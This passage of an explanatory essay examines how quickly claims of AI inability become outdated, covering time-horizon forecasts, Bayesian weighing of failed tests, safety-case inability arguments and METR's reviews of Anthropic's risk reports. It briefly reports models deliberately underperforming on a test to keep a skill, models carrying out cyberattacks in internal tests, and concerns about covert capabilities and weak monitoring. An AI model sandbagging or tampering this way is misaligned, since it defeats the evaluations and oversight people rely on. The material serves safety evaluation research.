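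This is a strong reason not to read the horizon as a measure of real work, but the 80% standard makes the gap look especially large. If a fifth of the tasks people give agents are impossible or badly described, no model can reach 80% at any task length. OpenAI's agents look far better against a 50% standard, with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation, not a METR measurement.

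### Forecasts that used the trend

Even people who know the trend well have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Greenblatt thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. That April, o3's horizon was about an hour and a half, so reaching eight hours would have required a doubling every seven weeks. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

Five months later, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast that was too cautious. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. That increase would take about 16 months if the horizon doubled every seven months and 9 if it doubled every four, so her forecast was between the two. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast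 had been much too conservative. Taken literally, the new estimate meant that the horizon had more than doubled in two and a half months. But the low end of its interval was barely above five hours, so the true increase could have been much smaller.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress on software repair than occurred. It had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%, as a commenter noted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Models passed 85% at some point between December 2025 and April 2026, so the forecast was roughly three to eight months early.

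In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that by early 2026 agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents anyone could build would score 87%. The actual scores in late 2025 were about 74% with a minimal harness and nearly 80% at best. The forecast was about 20 points too low for simple agents and about 7 too high for the best ones. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they might be too conservative because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer. The gap between the two kinds of agent was about 6 points instead of the predicted 33, apparently because newer models needed much less help from the software around them.

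The outcome of the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is still unknown. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. By that they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Even the most bullish of them had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

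## How should a new claim of inability be weighed?

Anyone who relies on a new claim of inability is betting that the tested model really lacks the skill and that the best models will still lack it when it matters. They can put rough odds on both bets, and this is easier when the testers have described the test well.

### What a description of a failure should include

Bowman proposed a rule of thumb for describing a model's failure on a test. The description should make clear:

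- what kind of model failed
- whether it is significantly less capable than the best available
- whether the testers deliberately set out to trick that model or one like it

The rule deliberately covers only failures. Bowman argues that researchers tend to repeat a success on the next generation of models but seldom retest old failures. He also thinks exaggerating models' failures undermines warnings about harm. A company that can see its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who call it incapable, even when they are right that it is biased.

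The rule would have caught some of the claims that aged worst, such as those based on models several years old. But a claim can satisfy all three conditions and still fall quickly. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the best models available when Meta tested whether it could exploit software flaws, and the claim based on that test lasted two months. Four more details would help:

| Detail | A case in which it mattered |
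|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | Tools and room to reason raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one of Meta's tests from 0.02 to 0.71 |
| Number of attempts | With those tools, 20 attempts instead of one raised the score to 1.00 |
| Conditions | AI lost its lead over elite debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did |
| Date of the test | *ChessArena* repeated in July 2026 that no model beat a weak chess program, about eight months after one had |

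The date should be that of the test and not of publication, since the two can be a year apart.

### How much one failure should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain skill, and the test fails 40% of the models that have it. Out of 100 such models, 30 would have the skill, and 12 of those would fail. The other 70 would all fail. So 12 of the 82 models that fail would have the skill, which means a model that fails still has about a 15% chance of having it.

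In general, if p is the chance before the test and m is the share of real skills that the test misses, the chance after a failure is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

This assumes that a model without the skill never passes, whether by luck or because it has seen the answers.

| Chance before the test | Test misses 10% | Test misses 40% | Test misses 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 30% | 4% | 15% | 23% |
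| 70% | 19% | 48% | 62% |

Testers rarely know how often their test misses a real skill, but the 23 BIG-Bench tasks give some idea. PaLM could beat the average person on 10 of them, but an ordinary prompt failed to show this on 4 of the 10 (40%). Codex could do so on 17, and an ordinary prompt failed to show it on 12 of those (71%). Both figures could be too low, since a better method might have revealed more tasks that the models could do.

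A second failure lowers the 15% to about 6%, but only if the two tests go wrong independently. Repeating a test with the same bad prompt adds almost no evidence. A tester who wants to strengthen a negative claim should change whatever is most likely to have hidden the skill, such as the prompt, the tools or the token budget.

### How quickly a claim goes out of date

If claims have a median life of m months and fall at a constant rate, the chance that one is still true after t months is

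0.5^(t/m)

If claims have a median lifespan of 12 months, close to the 11 months estimated from the 19 claims, and fail at a constant rate, a claim that is 18 months old has about a 35% chance of still being true (0.5^1.5). A constant rate means that an old claim is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. This assumption fits the 19 claims fairly well, since their survival curve is at about 40% after 18 months. The choice of median affects the result much more than this assumption does. With the 27-month median that results from counting only claims that were fully overturned, the chance rises to 63%.

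These odds are for a reader who knows only how old a claim is. Someone who finds a recent retest should use its result instead, and if the newest models also failed, should count the claim's age from the date of the retest. Finding no retest is less informative, because often nobody has tried to repeat the test.

The two calculations shouldn't be multiplied together, because the first is about the model that failed and the second is about the best models available now. Better prompts and tools ended several of the 19 claims, so the median life already reflects tests that missed a real skill.

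### A claim about Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

The claim does well on Bowman's three points. It names one model, Mythos 5, which was among the strongest of its time. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do, not to trick it.

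METR's summary says it tested the model through an API, but not when it ran the tests or how many attempts or tokens the model had. More importantly, METR could not find an upper limit because the tasks weren't hard enough, so the scores alone don't support the claim. The claim depends on other evidence: Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, made poor choices about what to measure and prioritize in an open-ended research task, and seemed to be about as good as the existing trend predicted. METR said a more confident judgment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

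To judge how likely a claim of inability is to be true, a reader needs a starting estimate. In March, OpenAI's agents had completed only 13% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so a 10% chance that Mythos 5 could reliably complete projects lasting weeks seems generous. If a test this brief would miss the skill half the time, failing to find it lowers the chance to about 5%. Most of the confidence in the claim therefore comes from the starting estimate, not the test.

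By early December the claim is almost six months old, and a typical claim of that age would have about a 71% chance of still being true of the best models. The chance should be a good deal higher for this claim, because tests since then show that newer models can't reliably do easier work. A model that can't reliably finish a day's work is very unlikely to finish a month's. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. In November, Epoch AI found that none of six models met its standard for an employee on any task.

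Unreleased models are harder to judge. In August, Anthropic revealed that its staff were heavily using a more capable successor to Mythos 5, called Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic considered it a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview. To assess another successor, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. This was much better evidence than METR had in June, though much of it came from Anthropic.

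The June claim is therefore probably still true. But it is a poor guide to the danger that most concerns METR, because AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it can run a whole project. Anthropic's early warning threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to speed it up. In August, Anthropic said that this had not happened yet, but that it was less confident in this assessment. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

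### How an inability argument works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument as one that has to hold even if the system tries to cause serious harm. A developer can instead argue that safeguards would stop the system (a control argument), or that the system would behave well even though it could do harm (a trustworthiness argument). The inability argument is the simplest of the three, and developers mostly relied on it in 2024.

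Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute worked out such an argument in detail for cyberattacks. The template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, has five main steps:

1. **Choose the danger.** The developer describes who might attack, how, and what. In the main example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest dangerous scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
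2. **Choose tasks to stand in for it.** Nobody can test a model on a real power station, so testers use exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.
3. **Set a limit.** Testers measure how well non-experts and apprentice security workers do on the exercises with only an internet search. The model must not lift a non-expert to the apprentice's level.
4. **Choose how to test.** The model can work alone, with some human guidance, or as an assistant to a human volunteer. An attacker might build an agent that is more capable than the attacker, so testing volunteers in a chat window isn't enough.
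5. **Show that the result is the model's best.** For the most serious attackers, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains become small and no failure looks accidental.

If the scores stay below the limit and each step is sound, the developer can conclude that the model doesn't create this danger. The template also lists ways the argument could fail. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. Attackers, especially governments, may have better private data for fine-tuning than the testers have. Even fine-tuning can miss an ability when the demonstrations are poor, as the experiments with deliberately hidden skills showed.

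Goemans and colleagues treat every step as true or false, but suggest that later versions could use probabilities. If an argument needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. The remaining 23% is the chance that the argument is flawed, not the chance that the model is dangerous, because the model may be safe even if one of the claims is false.

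The template itself contains a claim of inability that aged badly. In November 2024, it described deliberate underperformance on tests as hypothetical and said current models were very unlikely to be capable of it. The next month, Apollo Research reported that three models deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove the skill.

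### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

For several years, developers could say fairly confidently that their models wouldn't help a novice make a biological weapon, but in 2025 two of them stopped saying so.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. For every earlier model, it had clearly ruled out a level of danger that would require them. It said it could no longer do this for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was that dangerous. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, so the result was under the limit but close enough to cause concern.

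OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent in July. It said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. In February, OpenAI had already warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

These decisions reversed the burden of proof. Developers now added safeguards once tests could no longer rule out a dangerous skill, rather than waiting for tests to show one. Later evidence suggests that the danger may not have been as close as the companies feared, since models from mid-2025 gave novices no detectable help with laboratory work in Active Site's trial. However, that trial had too few successes to rule out a modest benefit, and its results weren't available when the companies had to decide. Acting before the evidence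 was conclusive made sense because unneeded safeguards mostly cost money and annoy legitimate users, while missing ones could contribute to an epidemic.

Anthropic's statements about misbehavior by the models themselves have moved in the same direction. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

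### What outside reviewers made of the argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show that a claim of inability can be right even when the evidence offered for it is weak. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR found too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research.

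Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) made a more elaborate case about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The first of its eight claims is an inability argument that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Other claims concern how likely misalignment is and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, that they might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognize tests more often than it thinks.

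In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. They mainly credited the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

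This review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic asked only for minor changes, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed. The finding is still worrying, because if the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, each more capable model weakens the reassurance unless safeguards or alignment improve enough to compensate.

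Outsiders can't easily check such judgments. Anthropic gave METR much more access for a deeper assessment in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

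### Margins, triggers and expiry dates

A developer that relies on an inability argument needs a gap between what its models can do now and what would be dangerous, and the gap must be larger if it tests less often. Suppose a developer requires stricter safeguards once an agent's 50% time horizon reaches 40 hours, and plans to test its newest model every six months. If horizons double every four months, they will grow about 2.8 times between tests (2^1.5), so today's horizon should be below about 14 hours. If better scaffolding could double the measured horizon, the limit falls to about 7 hours.

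The limit should apply to the top of the uncertainty range. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the uncertainty interval extended to 66 hours. A developer with a 14-hour limit would have concluded that it could wait if it had looked only at the central estimate.

An argument about a single model doesn't have to allow for newer models, but it still has to allow for better elicitation. Shevlane and colleagues say testing should continue after release because users may discover new uses and prompting methods, and developers often update the model or give it new tools. The model should be retested when any of these things happens, and also when the token budget increases or a similar model at another company succeeds at the task.

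Even if nothing triggers a retest, the claim should expire. If claims fail at a constant rate and half fail within 12 months, the chance that a claim is still true drops below 90% after about two months and below 80% after about four. These figures suggest that an annual review is too slow, but they are only a starting point because they come from a small set of claims, most of which were not about dangerous skills.

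Safety engineers already work this way in other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that a safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, is meant to be kept and revised from the start of a system's development until its retirement. Goemans and colleagues likewise want developers to commit in advance to a procedure for revising the argument and another for quickly taking the model offline. Developers can't take a model offline if anyone can download its weights, so the original argument for such a model has to be stronger.

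AI companies' frameworks contain parts of this:

- Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full retest after a fourfold increase in effective computation, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.
- Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.
- Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. A typical negative claim would have between an 84% and a 71% chance of surviving that long.
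- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for safety margins and for elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do. Signatories must generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied its conclusion to future models, but only within a stated scope, as METR noted in its review. That scope is a useful expiry condition, because a model outside it needs a new argument even if the report is only a week old.

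This leaves open what happens when an argument expires and nothing replaces it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, who objects that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, a company whose argument expires has to write a new report but doesn't have to change its plans.

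### If failures are temporary, why test?

One could object that this approach makes evaluation pointless, because whether a model passes or fails, the conclusion is that it has the skill or will have it soon.

But decisions rarely depend on what models will never do. A company deciding whether to release a model next week needs to know what that model can do with the tools people are likely to give it over the next few months. Failure on a careful test is good evidence about that. In the first example above, the failure halved the chance that the model had the skill. With a test that missed only 10% of the skills that models really have, a failure would have lowered the chance from 30% to 4%.

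Predictions that models will soon succeed can also be wrong by years, and assuming the worst has downsides. Forecasters expected about 20 novices with AI models to complete the virus tasks, and only four did. In poker and Connect Four, recent models still lose to specialized programs. Someone who assumed every failure would soon disappear would have been wrong about all of these, and could not have distinguished them from the claims of inability that fell within months. Repeated tests can help distinguish them, because five failures in a row with scores rising from 5% to 60% are a stronger sign of coming success than five failures near zero.

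The objection is partly right, because an inability argument needs tests that the model fails, and those are running out. METR couldn't establish an upper limit for Mythos 5 with 38 of its hardest tasks. Without such tests, a developer has to show that its safeguards work or that its model can be trusted, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't find Anthropic's evidence on either point strong enough to be the main reason for thinking the risk was low.
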